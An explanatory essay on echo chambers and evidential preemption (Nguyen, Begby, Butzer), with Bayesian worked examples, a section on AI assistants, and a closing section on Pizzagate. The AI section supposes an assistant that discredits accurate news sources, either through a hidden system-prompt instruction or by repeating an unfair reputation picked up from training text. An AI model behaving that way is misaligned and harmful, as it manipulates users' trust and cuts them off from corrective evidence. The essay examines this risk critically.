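# Echo chambers that discredit outside sources, and whether AI assistants could create them

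## Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

Social epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how people acquire knowledge and false beliefs from one another. It has recently examined false beliefs that survive in a group even though the correction is easy to find. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports that a town's water contains lead, but two residents, Ana and Ben, keep insisting that the water is safe. Ana never saw the report because she gets her news from friends, and none of them passed it on. Ben read the whole report but dismissed it because people he trusts told him long ago that the paper makes things up. If someone shows Ana the report, she will probably change her mind, whereas reading it did not change Ben's.

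Ana is in an epistemic bubble ("epistemic" means "related to knowledge") and Ben is in an echo chamber. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defined the terms this way in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), and complained that journalists and scholars used them interchangeably. He thought the confusion did practical harm because people who mistake an echo chamber for a bubble will propose the wrong solution.

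### Testimony and trust

Everyone believes things because other people told them, and nobody could manage otherwise, so Ben did not go wrong just by doing so. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for what people learn from others rather than observe or work out themselves. Nearly everything anyone knows comes from testimony.

Nguyen uses his own belief in climate change as an example. He has gathered none of the evidence himself. He trusts science journalists, who trust the institutions that decide who counts as a qualified scientist. Even if he had joined an expedition to drill core samples in the Arctic, he could not have analysed the cores or told whether somebody else had analysed them properly. The climatologist who does analyse them depends on statisticians, chemists and the programmers who wrote her software, so nobody in the chain has checked everything.

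Similarly, a patient who cannot judge a surgeon's skill relies on licensing boards, peer-reviewed journals and the hiring practices of universities. Trust in one field also supports trust in another. Nguyen trusts mechanical engineers because their machines work, applied physicists because the engineers trust them, and theoretical physicists because the applied physicists do.

Showing people evidence is less effective than it sounds, because most evidence reaches them as somebody's report, and it moves them only as far as they trust whoever is reporting. Philosophers express confidence as a credence, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Suppose Ana and Ben both start with a credence of 0.1 that their water is unsafe, and then a newspaper reports lead in the pipes. The report might raise Ana's credence to 0.8. Ben thinks the paper would have printed the story whether or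 not there was lead, so he stays near 0.1. His credence is reasonable given what he believes about the paper, so the problem is that belief.

### Epistemic bubbles

Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble as a network with inadequate coverage because it leaves out relevant sources. The sources it does include can all be reliable. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from professors of aesthetics, who are intelligent but mostly interested in opera, ballet and avant-garde art. He would hear about every new development in the New York art scene, but he might miss what was happening in rap, or that his country was sliding into fascism.

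Bubbles form easily and usually without malice. People choose friends they like, tend to like those who resemble them, and then rely on those friends for news. Social scientists call the habit of seeking out like-minded sources selective exposure. Governments can also create bubbles through censorship, and companies can create them with software that selects what each user sees. Eli Pariser, an American author and activist, coined the term "filter bubble" for what such software produces. Filter bubbles are one kind of epistemic bubble. Others form without algorithms, such as a neighbourhood where everybody votes the same way.

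Besides keeping facts out, a bubble inflates its members' confidence in what they already think. Agreement is normally good evidence, but only if each person adds new information. Suppose Ana gives a rumour a credence of 0.5, and each of her friends is three times as likely to repeat it if it is true as if it is false. Hearing it from one friend should raise her credence to 0.75. If two more friends have looked into it independently and say the same, her credence can rise to 0.9 and then to about 0.96. If those two merely copied the first, it should stay at 0.75. Nguyen borrows an image from Wittgenstein to illustrate the mistake of counting copies, comparing it to leafing through a stack of identical newspapers and growing surer of the headline with each one.

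If someone who believes in the Paleo diet picks trusted advisers because they believe in it too, the advisers will all agree about the diet. The selection guarantees this even if each adviser reached the conclusion independently, without copying anyone. Nguyen does not dismiss all agreement that depends on whom people choose to trust. Most scientists who accept climate change have never examined the data and trust the specialists, but their agreement is still some evidence because they had good reasons for choosing whom to trust.

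The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who brought the phrase "echo chamber" into the debate about the internet, also emphasizes repeated agreement. He studies group polarization, in which people who lean the same way talk mostly with one another and end up leaning further. He argues that they hear too few opposing arguments and too much corroboration, and that technology makes this worse by letting them avoid the public forums where they would run into other opinions. He therefore proposes more exposure, for instance through publicly funded news sites with diverse coverage. Nguyen objects that this diagnosis and remedy address bubbles, while Sunstein's examples, which include conspiracy theorists and terrorists, seem to include both bubbles and echo chambers, since some of those people have heard the other side many times.

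### Echo chambers

Nguyen defines an echo chamber as an epistemic community, meaning a group of people who rely on one another for knowledge, whose members trust each other far more than they trust everyone else. Under his definition, the community must discredit outsiders, for example as incompetent, dishonest or malicious, and not merely fail to mention them. It must also amplify its own members' credentials, so that they receive very high trust. Members must agree with certain core beliefs, including some that support this gap in trust. Ben's circle might expect its members to believe that the town's water is safe, and also that the newspaper is in the pay of a bottled-water company. Anyone who accepts the second belief has a reason to discount the newspaper's reporting on the water.

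The conditions strengthen one another. Members believe that outsiders are liars because trusted insiders keep saying so. Their distrust then leads them to dismiss objections that might have lowered their opinion of the insiders. Nguyen argues that in a healthy network, a steady supply of objections limits how far anyone trusts a single authority. Once a community has discredited all the objectors, its trust in a favoured figure can grow without limit.

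This is how Ben's predicament differs from Ana's. A member of an echo chamber has a reason to dismiss outsiders before meeting them, whereas a person in a bubble does not. Nguyen compares the process to a traditional account of cults, in which recruits learn to distrust everybody outside. He notes that some scholars of religion reject that account, but his argument depends only on the mechanism, not on whether cults use it. An echo chamber may have further defences, though the definition does not require them. These include warnings that predict what critics will say, which the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential preemption, and beliefs that turn criticism into confirmation. Nguyen writes that every plausible real case he has come across had some version of such beliefs.

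Nguyen's account could explain why some people deny climate change even after seeing the evidence, which gaps in coverage cannot. He argues that these people care about truth and reason passably well, but start from badly mistaken beliefs about whom to trust. He also thinks that somebody usually sets up or maintains an echo chamber to hold power. But he calls this likely rather than necessary, and his definition does not require intent. A community could develop the same pattern of trust without anyone planning it.

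The definition may be too broad. Carey and Ventham (2025), in *There is no fresh air*, test it on the regular customers of a corner shop, who share core beliefs such as that money can be exchanged for goods. A man walks in and declares that everything should be free and that money isn't real. The customers laugh about him afterwards, which reinforces their shared beliefs. Carey and Ventham conclude that the customers are in an echo chamber, that everyone is in a great many, and that people need them because nobody could get anything done while reopening every assumption. They argue the same about a university chemistry department whose students dismiss a classmate's doubts about science as the product of clickbait videos.

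Nguyen had already answered part of this objection in *Am I in an echo chamber?* (2018), an essay on Cardiff University's blog. He points out that medical researchers ignore most of the people who offer them theories about health, because they would be overwhelmed otherwise. So whether systematic distrust makes a group an echo chamber depends on the reason for it. An echo chamber dismisses outsiders because they are outsiders, whereas a sound community tries to dismiss people for being unreliable and stays open to anyone who can demonstrate knowledge. By this standard the corner shop looks harmless, because the customers laughed at what the man said and would have laughed at one of their own for saying it. However, the standard is hard to apply from within. Ben, for example, thinks he distrusts the newspaper because it takes bribes, not because it is an outsider.

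### The study behind the concept

Nguyen built his account on an empirical study of American conservative media. Jamieson and Cappella (2008), in *Echo Chamber*, examined Rush Limbaugh's radio show, then the most popular political talk programme in the United States, together with two programmes on Fox News and the opinion pages of the *Wall Street Journal*. They found that all of these outlets presented the mainstream media as liberal, biased against conservatives and therefore untrustworthy.

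Jamieson and Cappella discuss the case of Trent Lott, a Republican senator who seemed to endorse the segregationist past of his colleague Strom Thurmond. They report that Limbaugh called the remarks "utterly indefensible" and added that there was a double standard. Conservative outlets then accused the mainstream press of hypocrisy, while using its reports when convenient. A listener could learn from this coverage what Lott had said and also gain a new reason to distrust the people who had reported it.

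Jamieson and Cappella used "echo chamber" to mean a "bounded, enclosed media space" that can magnify messages and insulate them from rebuttal. Nguyen instead defined an echo chamber as a community, and he made distrust part of the definition.

The two researchers relied mainly on surveys to find out how the programmes affected their audiences. During the election year of 1996 they interviewed 2,402 people in five waves, and separated regular Limbaugh listeners from regular listeners to other hosts and from people who heard no political talk radio. They later used the National Annenberg Election Surveys of 2000 and 2004, each with more than 79,000 respondents. Roughly 70% of Limbaugh's listeners called themselves conservative, so any difference the surveys found between them and other people might reflect who tunes in rather than the effect of the show.

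In an experiment in May 1996, Jamieson and Cappella recruited 442 people around Philadelphia, for $70 each, to listen to five one-hour tapes over a week. They randomly assigned participants to Limbaugh, other conservative hosts, liberal hosts, a mixture, a political programme on public radio, or non-political talk radio. They write that the results often support a direct effect of the programmes but do not rule out that the audience selects itself, and they call their overall case circumstantial. Five hours of tape is also far less than years of daily listening, and a week is too short to show how long any effect lasts.

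Some of Jamieson and Cappella's findings don't fit the picture of a single, sealed-off conservative world. They saw the same protective effect among CNN viewers and National Public Radio listeners, who tended to hold on to Democratic claims and reject Republican ones, and had distorted ideas of where Republicans stood. Limbaugh's listeners also didn't boycott other media. They had once followed mainstream broadcast and cable news more closely than other people of similar education and income. By 2004 they were drifting towards Fox, which Jamieson and Cappella describe as a tendency rather than a "mass exodus". In their view, the change was mainly in what listeners took away from the mainstream news when they did see it.

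### What exposure data can show

Many social scientists have looked for echo chambers by measuring what people read and watch. James Nelson and James Webster found that American liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites and spend similar amounts of time on them. Seth Flaxman and colleagues found that social media seem to increase people's contact with outlets from across the political divide. Both teams thought their results cast doubt on both filter bubbles and echo chambers.

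Nguyen accepts the data but only half of the conclusion. People who regularly see sources from the other side are probably not in a bubble, but they could still be in an echo chamber if they distrust those sources. A researcher who tracked Ben's reading would see that he takes the local paper and finishes the articles, but not whether he trusts them. Nguyen also suggests that exposure can strengthen an echo chamber with the right defences, because each hostile report can confirm what members already think of the people who wrote it.

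*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 129 quantitative studies of social media. Studies of homophily, the tendency of people to link up with others like themselves, often supported the existence of echo chambers. Studies of the content that people actually see, including surveys of their wider media use, tended to go against it. Hartmann and colleagues deliberately use one term for Sunstein's idea and Pariser's, and the definition they cite as typical describes opinions that grow stronger through repeated contact with similar people, without mentioning trust. Under that definition, a positive finding may show only a bubble, and a negative one does not rule out the kind of trouble Ben is in.

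Nguyen rebuts an objection to the existence of echo chambers but doesn't prove that they exist. Proving it would require measuring whether people believe the outside reports they encounter, and why they don't when they don't. Jamieson and Cappella made some progress on this, and Nguyen relies heavily on their circumstantial evidence when he writes that there is probably at least one vast partisan echo chamber in American politics.

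### A wider definition

Benjamin Elzinga separates the two phenomena less sharply. His *Echo Chambers and Audio Signal Processing* (2020) compares Sunstein's popular usage, which defines echo chambers by the voices they leave out, with Nguyen's, which defines them by trust and distrust, and argues for a more comprehensive treatment than either. Elzinga holds that leaving voices out and distrusting outsiders both help to sustain an echo chamber.

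Limbaugh's audience offers some evidence that distrust of outside sources and lack of exposure to them can occur together. His listeners heard daily that the mainstream media were untrustworthy, and over the years they used those media less. The two could plausibly reinforce each other, because people have little reason to follow a source they distrust, and the less they follow it, the fewer chances they have to see it get something right. Nguyen allows that a community can practise both forms of exclusion to varying degrees.

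The definition of an echo chamber determines which evidence is relevant. If leaving out other sources can help sustain an echo chamber, studies of media diets are relevant to echo chambers, and a more varied diet might weaken one. If distrust is the defining feature, those studies apply only to bubbles, and the remedy has to address trust. Nguyen's narrower definition is more useful for studying warnings, because a warning about a newspaper doesn't change readers' access to it, only how much they believe it.

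### AI assistants as a source of warnings

In the cases so far, radio hosts, friends or fellow members of a group warned others about a source. An AI assistant can now give the same kind of warning. An assistant is a conversational program built on a language model, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to give useful replies. The model produces each reply from text that the program supplies, only part of which the user typed. That text usually begins with the system prompt, standing instructions that a developer wrote before the conversation. A system prompt, which users often cannot see, may set the assistant's tone, rule out certain subjects, or name sources to prefer or to treat with suspicion.

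Many assistants can also search the web. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages or extracts from them, and the model uses these to write an answer. The answer often includes links to pages that are supposed to support particular statements. A user can follow a link to check a statement, and sometimes finds that the page does not quite support it. Omissions are much harder to check for, because the answer does not show which relevant pages the search failed to return.

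Some assistants also have a memory. They store facts about a user, such as an occupation or a low opinion of a newspaper, and add them to the text of later conversations, so a remark can affect answers months later.

An assistant with these parts becomes another intermediary through which a person learns what others report about the world. It can fail a user as Ana's friends failed her, by leaving out the report about the lead. It can also do what Ben's friends did and tell the user beforehand that the newspaper makes things up. That warning might be accurate and useful. But if it is wrong, a user who believes it has a reason to disregard the reports that could correct the error.

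One user and one program hardly make a community in Nguyen's sense, which has members and requirements for joining. But he has written elsewhere about "personal" echo chambers, which a well-meaning person can build alone on subjects such as morals or art, where no outside test shows who the real experts are. A single assistant may also talk with millions of people, and could give them all the same warning about the same source. What happens to one user, or to a whole population, if the warnings come from an assistant?

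## Whether an advance warning can make later evidence count for less

Ben dismissed a true report about his town's water because friends had warned him about the newspaper. The philosopher Endre Begby argues that such a warning can make it reasonable to give later evidence less weight. Ben may simply have been gullible, but if Begby is right, an assistant's warnings could mislead careful people too. Butzer (2024) replies in *Against Evidential Preemption* that the warning has no force of its own, and that any force it seems to have comes from the listener's existing trust in the speaker.

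### Evidential preemption

*Evidential Preemption* (Begby, 2021) describes speakers who make a claim and warn that the audience will later meet what looks like evidence against it. They suggest that this evidence is misleading, or that they have already allowed for it, so nobody needs to change their mind when it turns up. A cautious speaker, by contrast, might mention such evidence to keep listeners open-minded. Begby's book *Prejudice*, from the same year, gives a formula for the tactic, which Butzer quotes: "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p".

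Begby takes one example from the American pundit Bill O'Reilly, who told his audience in 2015 that wages had fallen under President Obama. O'Reilly predicted that Obama would blame the recession he inherited, but said the real causes were machines replacing people and the high cost of doing business in America. Anyone who later heard Obama mention the recession had already heard O'Reilly dismiss that explanation. O'Reilly offered no evidence against it. Begby points out that a speaker using this tactic doesn't need to, because he can acknowledge that others hold a view without arguing against it or even denying it.

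Begby calls this neutralization. The speaker predicts the contrary evidence and gives the impression of having taken it into account. In source discrediting, the speaker attacks the reliability of the people who will offer the evidence. If one of Ben's friends had said, "The paper will tell you there's lead in the water, but I've looked into it and the water's fine," that would have been neutralization. Telling him that the paper takes bribes from a bottled-water company would have been source discrediting. Many real warnings both predict the evidence and discredit its source.

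Such warnings are useful to speakers, who know their audience will hear the other side when they aren't there to answer it. Begby thinks the tactic allows a kind of manipulation he calls "epistemic grooming", but he also thinks it has honest uses, such as guiding people with limited knowledge through complicated evidence. A doctor who tells a patient to expect false rumours about a vaccine is doing much the same thing, and so are psychologists who warn people about misinformation in advance, which they call prebunking.

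### Begby's two arguments

Nobody in this debate doubts that the tactic persuades people. Begby makes the stronger claim that it can change what a person ought, rationally, to believe. His main argument has four steps:

1. If a listener is justified in believing what a speaker says, she is also justified in assuming that he formed his view from a large and representative share of the evidence, and weighed it properly.
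2. So whatever justifies her trust in his claim also justifies her trust in his assessment of the total evidence.
3. His warning is part of that assessment, since it gives his verdict on one piece of the evidence.
4. So unless she has some separate reason for doubt, she cannot accept the claim and refuse the warning.

Begby adds that if the listener doubts the speaker's ability to weigh the evidence, she should trust his claim less by the same amount. If she has no such doubts, she may conclude that anyone who later cites q against p is wrong or misinformed. In Begby's view, people who reason this way inside an echo chamber need not be lazy or closed-minded.

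This is part of a larger case that prejudiced beliefs can be justified. In a review of *Prejudice*, McKenna recounts Begby's example of Jonny, who sees mostly boys in his maths class and often hears from teachers that boys are better at maths. Begby argues that Jonny may be justified in believing them. If the teachers also told him not to trust anyone who said otherwise, he would seem to be justified in believing that too, and this would give his prejudice some protection against correction. McKenna notes that Begby shows only that prejudiced beliefs would be justified under certain conditions, not that those of actual people often are.

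Begby's second argument relies on Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence when new evidence arrives. Other things being equal, evidence can change a credence more when it is surprising than when it is expected. A speaker who predicts the other side's testimony makes it unsurprising, so it should have less effect when it comes.

Someone who is already certain that she will hear a piece of testimony learns nothing from hearing it. But she must have become certain at some point, and the argument leaves out how that should have affected her credence.

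### Smith and Jones

Suppose Ana moves to another town and has no idea whether the water there is safe, so her credence that it is safe is 0.5. She asks Smith, an engineer who is right about such things 80% of the time, and he says it is safe. He is four times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false (0.8 against 0.2), so his testimony has a likelihood ratio of 4. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence is worthless, as the newspaper's report was to Ben.

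To apply the ratio, Ana turns her credence into odds and multiplies them by it. A credence of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, so Smith's testimony raises her odds to 4 to 1, a credence of 0.80. Then she meets Jones, who is right 70% of the time and says the water is unsafe. He would say that 30% of the time if the water were safe and 70% if it weren't, so his ratio is 3/7. Multiplying 4 by 3/7 gives odds of 12 to 7, and her credence falls to 0.63.

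Now suppose Smith had said, "The water is safe, but Jones will tell you it isn't," and Ana had fully believed the prediction. Since she already knew how often Jones is right, she should have lowered her credence to 0.63 at once. Her credence then stays the same when Jones speaks, because his opinion had its full effect when Smith predicted it. This may look as though Smith's warning has neutralized Jones.

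Before any warning, Ana should have put the chance of Jones disagreeing with Smith at 38%. Her credence of 0.80 was the weighted average of the 0.63 she would hold if he disagreed and the 0.90 she would hold if he agreed. Smith's prediction ruled out agreement, the more reassuring outcome, so learning this had to make her less sure about the water.

Butzer notes that listeners are rarely certain that a prediction will come true, so the actual denial still lowers their credence slightly. If Ana were 90% sure that Smith had predicted Jones correctly, her credence would fall to about 0.66 at the warning and then to 0.63 when Jones spoke.

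In source discrediting, by contrast, Smith doesn't predict which side Jones will take, but tells Ana that Jones is only guessing. If she fully believes this, Jones's testimony has a ratio of 1, and her confidence stays at 0.80 whatever he says. If she half believes it, she should treat Jones as right 60% of the time, midway between 70% and the 50% of a coin toss. His denial then has a ratio of 2/3 and lowers her confidence to 0.73.

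| What Smith adds about Jones | Ana's credence after Smith | After Jones denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Jones will deny it (fully believed) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Jones is only guessing (half believed) | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Jones is only guessing (fully believed) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

These figures depend on Smith and Jones making their mistakes independently. Whether the water is safe or unsafe, Smith being right must not make Jones any more or less likely to be right. If both had relied on the same faulty laboratory, multiplying their ratios would be wrong. The figures also require that each of them is equally reliable whether the water is safe or unsafe, and that Smith could predict Jones's opinion equally well in either case. Finally, Ana's opinion about whether Jones is guessing must be independent of her opinion about the water.

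The last assumption is the weakest, because if Smith is wrong about the water, he may well be wrong about Jones too. Suppose his two claims are either both true or both false, and Ana gives each a probability of 0.80. Jones's denial should then lower her confidence in the claim about the water to 0.74. It would have lowered it only to 0.77 if she had held the same 0.80 confidence in the warning on independent grounds. Someone who accepts a claim and a warning from the same speaker should therefore let contrary evidence count a little against both.

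### Whether the order of evidence matters

Butzer reports that Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, raised another objection in 2024. In his example, two experts disagree, each is ready to warn people about the other, and a coin toss decides which of them a listener meets first. If the first warning works as Begby describes, the listener should side with whichever expert she meets first and dismiss the other. Kelly considers a belief settled by this kind of accident irrational, and thinks the result comes close to reducing Begby's view to absurdity.

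The objection relies on a principle called the commutativity of evidence, which holds that the order in which people acquire their evidence makes no difference to what they should believe, just as 4 times 3/7 equals 3/7 times 4. Kelly had used the principle in an earlier paper, *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, against a line of reasoning that the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous. In Kripke's reasoning, a man who believes that the death penalty deters murder infers that any evidence to the contrary is misleading. It seems sensible to ignore misleading evidence, so he decides to ignore all evidence to the contrary.

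A friend of the American philosopher C. S. Peirce reasoned this way. Kelly recounts that the friend begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade, which Peirce already admitted was the true doctrine. Gilbert Harman identified the mistake in this reasoning. Peirce may have been justified in his opinion before he read the newspaper, and so justified in expecting any argument against free trade to mislead him. But once he had read a good argument against it, he might no longer be justified in his opinion, and would then have lost his reason for dismissing the argument.

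Begby concedes the coin-toss case in his 2024 reply to Kelly, but has a hunch that the order of evidence can matter when much of it is "higher-order", meaning evidence about other evidence, such as a remark about whether a witness is reliable. Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, argue that on standard assumptions nearly all evidence is partly of this kind. If so, the principle could apply to few cases once higher-order evidence is exempted.

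The principle has critics. Many philosophers also want the significance of every experience to depend on background assumptions, but Weisberg, in *Commutativity or Holism?*, shows that the usual Bayesian rules for learning from experience cannot satisfy both demands. Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, finds that a well-known rule for giving equal weight to a disagreeing peer can yield different results depending on when other evidence arrives. Kelly himself doesn't regard any version of the principle as beyond dispute, and says his main objections don't presuppose it.

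Begby may not need to reject it. He points out that a speaker can get a similar effect after the event. When someone protests that S disagrees, the speaker answers, "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?!" Butzer agrees that a warning given afterwards could have the same effect, and calls Kelly's emphasis on timing a red herring.

If Ana hears Jones first, her confidence that the water is safe drops from 0.5 to 0.30. If Smith then says that it is safe and persuades her that Jones was guessing, she should undo that drop and end at 0.80, the same as if Smith had spoken first. In the coin-toss case, the two experts' accusations deserve equal weight, so if the experts are equally reliable, she should end at 0.5. If she sided with the first speaker, she would be counting his accusation and ignoring the other expert's. The order can still matter in practice, because someone who hears the warning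 first may never go to see Jones.

### The trust behind a warning

Butzer bases his own objection on what listeners should think when they hear the warning. Suppose a man asks a stranger for the time. If she says it is 2 pm, he can reasonably believe her, even though he knows almost nothing about her. But if she adds that other people may tell him it is 4 pm, he should be less sure, because she has given him a reason to think that the time is in dispute.

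This exposes a gap in Begby's main argument. Even if a listener cannot accept the speaker's claim while rejecting his warning, she can respond to the warning by trusting him less about everything. If Smith's remark about Jones led Ana to think that Smith was right only 70% of the time, the two men's testimony would cancel out and her confidence would return to 0.5.

Begby had foreseen cases like the stranger's. He thinks preemption fails in them because it is hard to imagine why others would be wrong, or would lie, about the time of day. He expects it to work best in politics, where people readily imagine such reasons. Butzer tries a political example. Someone who knows little about law asks a passer-by about the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its earlier ruling on abortion. She answers that others will defend the decision because *Roe* was wrong from the start,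 but that the court should have respected precedent. If the next person does defend the decision on those grounds, Butzer thinks it would be absurd to ignore him, and even more absurd to trust the first passer-by more for having predicted what he would say.

The same words carry more weight from a professor of constitutional law. Her listener can reasonably dismiss the opposite opinion from a television pundit or someone in a bar, but he could have done so without the warning because he already trusted her far more than them. If an equally eminent professor disagrees with her, the warning doesn't justify ignoring that professor. Likewise, O'Reilly's warnings persuade an audience that already trusts him, but they would do little to discredit Sean Hannity, another conservative host, among viewers who trust Hannity more.

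The arithmetic supports Butzer when the gap in trust is very large. If Smith were right 99% of the time, Jones's denial would lower Ana's confidence only from 0.99 to 0.98, and a prediction from Smith would affect only the timing of that drop.

Begby's best case comes from his reply to Kelly, where he imagines a listener who has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones's credentials. Smith tells her that p, and warns her that she will probably hear contrary testimony from Jones and that it is unreliable. Begby says that without the warning, she might later have had to lower her credence in p, because Jones also seems sincere and credible. Butzer answers that the warning itself tells her that an apparently credible person disagrees, so she should lower her credence as soon as she hears it. The reduction may be small if Smith is a known expert, but it should still be counted.

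That would be a complete answer if Smith had only predicted what Jones would say. But Begby describes Smith as also calling Jones's testimony unreliable, which is source discrediting, and Butzer says at the outset that he will deal only with neutralization. In the table, Butzer's answer fits the row where Smith predicts the denial, while Begby's case is closer to the rows where Smith says that Jones is guessing. A bare prediction leaves Ana at 0.63, the same as if Smith had said nothing about Jones. An accusation that she fully believes keeps her at 0.80. Her trust in Smith alone could not have kept her there, because she trusted him just as much when he said nothing about Jones.

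Butzer's point about trust still applies in part, because the same accusation from a passer-by should hardly move Ana. But she also needs a reason to trust Smith's judgment of other people. She knows that he is right about water 80% of the time, which doesn't show that he can tell a careful reporter from a careless one, or that he would be fair to a rival. Begby's third step treats the warning as one more part of a speaker's assessment of the evidence about p, but a warning about a person may require knowledge that the speaker's record on p gives no reason to expect.

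### How much trust an assistant deserves

Butzer and Begby agree that a warning can matter when the listener has good reason to trust the speaker highly. So whether an assistant could rationally lead Ana to discount a newspaper depends on how much she should trust the assistant, and on what subject.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) discusses when an AI system's output should outweigh a person's own judgement. Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, hold that an authority's verdict should replace a layperson's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. They also call this preemption, though it requires no warning about anyone else. The usual argument is that if a system has a much better track record than its user, she is likely to make the answer worse by mixing in her own opinion.

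Lange applies this view to AI and rejects it. One of his worries is that users will see how often a system is right and assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. A speaker creates the same impression by neutralization, but here it can arise without anyone saying anything. A user who believes that an assistant has read everything may assume that its answer already accounts for any objection she finds. That assumption could easily be false, since a search may have missed the page where she found the objection.

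He recommends that people defer by default to a system that has proved itself, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The matter lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

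A warning about sources can disable the third of these safeguards. If the newspaper contradicts the assistant, Ana should reconsider, as long as the paper is about as reliable as the assistant. But the assistant may already have told her that it isn't. If she trusts the assistant on that too, the paper's disagreement no longer gives her a reason to reconsider.

A similar but far more serious difficulty arises with human experts. Lackey (2021), in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, argues against the view that an expert's testimony defeats the listener's other reasons. A predatory expert uses his professional authority as cover for abusing people within his own field. Her chief example is Larry Nassar, a doctor for the US women's gymnastics team who sexually assaulted hundreds of girls and young women under the guise of treatment. If a patient had to replace her own reasons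 with her doctor's word, she would have to believe him when he called the procedure standard, and set aside whatever made her suspect an assault. Lackey concludes that a theory with this result must be wrong.

Jäger (2024), in *False Authorities*, argues that Nassar was a real expert but not a genuine authority for the patients he deceived. On Jäger's account, a genuine authority must be competent to help people find out what they want to know and must reliably use that competence to do so. Nassar's patients had good reason to think that a national team doctor met both conditions, but they were wrong about the second.

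Lackey's opponents can reply that the patient keeps more of her own reasons than this suggests. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrow form of the replacement view, under which an expert's word replaces only evidence that belongs to the expert's field. A patient needs no medical training to see that an honest doctor and an abuser would both call the procedure standard, so the doctor's assurance is no evidence that he isn't abusing her. In the terms used for Smith and Jones, it has a likelihood ratio of 1. A patient could therefore rationally doubt such a doctor, but she has to suspect him before she will think of reasoning this way.

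Hexsel's test also applies to warnings. A politician who has taken bribes will say that the newspaper about to expose him is dishonest, and an innocent politician may say the same of a newspaper about to slander him. Readers therefore learn little about the newspaper from the attack alone. To judge an AI assistant's warning, they would need to know whether it would have given the same warning about an honest paper. If a developer's system prompt told it to describe the paper as unreliable, it probably would have. A user who knew of the instruction should ignore the warning and trust the paper as much as she did before.

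Ana often can't see the system prompt, however, and she can't infer its contents from the assistant's competence at other tasks. The problem can also arise without a malicious developer, because the assistant may have learned a source's unfair reputation from its training text and repeat it to everyone who asks. If Ana had no prior doubts about Jones, and thought it as likely as not that the assistant's warning about him had no basis in his record, her confidence in the warning should be at most 0.5. His denial would then bring her confidence to 0.73 or lower.

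Lange doubts that many current systems have earned strong deference, because they would need sustained accuracy in a defined field, continuing checks, and a way for users to notice errors. He thinks some narrow systems can come close, such as programs for reading medical images that have passed rigorous clinical testing. A biopsy can show whether such a program was right about a tumour, but no comparable test shows whether an assistant was right to call a newspaper dishonest. Excellent results in mathematics would not make up for that, because they come from another field.

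The natural way to check such a warning is to look at the newspaper's record, but this only works for someone who still trusts the paper a little. If Ana is certain that the paper prints its stories regardless of the facts, each new report has a likelihood ratio of 1 for her, even an accurate report that the assistant was wrong about the paper. She could still learn of the mistake from a source the warning didn't cover, such as a laboratory that tests her tap water.

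## How criticism from outside can strengthen trust inside

Someone who is certain that a newspaper ignores the facts learns nothing from its reports, but reading them doesn't make her any surer of her own opinion. Some communities hold beliefs under which criticism from outsiders does raise members' confidence in the view that the outsiders criticize. This is disagreement reinforcement, and Nguyen explains it with an invented cult. The leader teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control the mind of everyone outside the group. He adds that the ghosts hate the group for knowing about them, so outsiders will call it a cult and its members lunatics. The process then runs as follows:

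1. The leader predicts that outsiders will deny the ghosts exist, and gives a hostile motive for the denial.
2. Outsiders hear about the group and deny that the ghosts exist.
3. Members expected this, so it does little to change their minds about the ghosts.
4. Members notice that the leader's prediction came true, and trust him more.
5. When he makes his next prediction, they give it more weight than the last one.

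The first three steps are evidential preemption, and philosophers disagree about its rational force. In the fourth step, the denial also counts as a success for the leader, and Nguyen writes that this gives his followers "some reason" to trust him more.

A leader's correct prediction that outsiders will criticize the group may be a very weak reason to trust him. A leader who made the ghosts up could predict just as easily that people would call his followers lunatics. Suppose a member thinks he is equally likely to be an expert on ghosts or a fraud. She also thinks an expert would predict the outsiders' reaction correctly 95% of the time, and a fraud 90% of the time. His success should raise her confidence that he is an expert only from 50% to 51%. If she was already certain that outsiders would deny the group's claims, their denials should not raise her confidence at all.

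### Pizzagate

Nguyen's real example is Pizzagate, a false conspiracy theory that spread online during the 2016 American election. Its believers held that Hillary Clinton and other Democrats ran a child sex-trafficking ring from Comet Ping Pong, a pizza restaurant in Washington. *How Pizzagate went from fake news to a real problem* (Gillin, 2016) reported that Edgar Maddison Welch, a 28-year-old from North Carolina, entered the restaurant with an assault rifle on 4 December to "self-investigate". He fired the gun but injured nobody, and surrendered after finding no captive children. He later admitted that "the intel on this wasn't 100%", according to *Tall Tales Spread by Alex Jones Breed Dangerous Plots*, an article from the SPLC, an American civil rights organisation.

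Welch had risked prison to rescue the children, so he should have been an unusually persuasive witness for other believers. But Nguyen recounts that users of the online forum where the theory had grown decided he was a paid actor, and took his failure to find anything as further proof of a powerful conspiracy. In *Conspiracy theorists*, an Associated Press report, Nuckols (2016) found the same reaction on blogs, YouTube channels and internet radio shows. Believers called the incident a "false flag", an event that powerful people stage as a cover-up or distraction. They pointed out that Welch had dabbled in film acting and had a profile on a movie database. One of them, a former philosophy professor, told Nuckols that the conspirators had staged the visit to smear the alternative media.

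The restaurant's owner had already invited several protesters in to look around. They filmed a tour, which did not show the basement described in the rumours because the building has none. The Ringer (2016) reported that believers held to the theory more firmly the more senior or neutral the person denying it was. That is a journalist's impression, and the people who posted most may not have been typical of those who believed the theory. Experiments on exposure to opposing media are a better test of whether denials generally have this effect.

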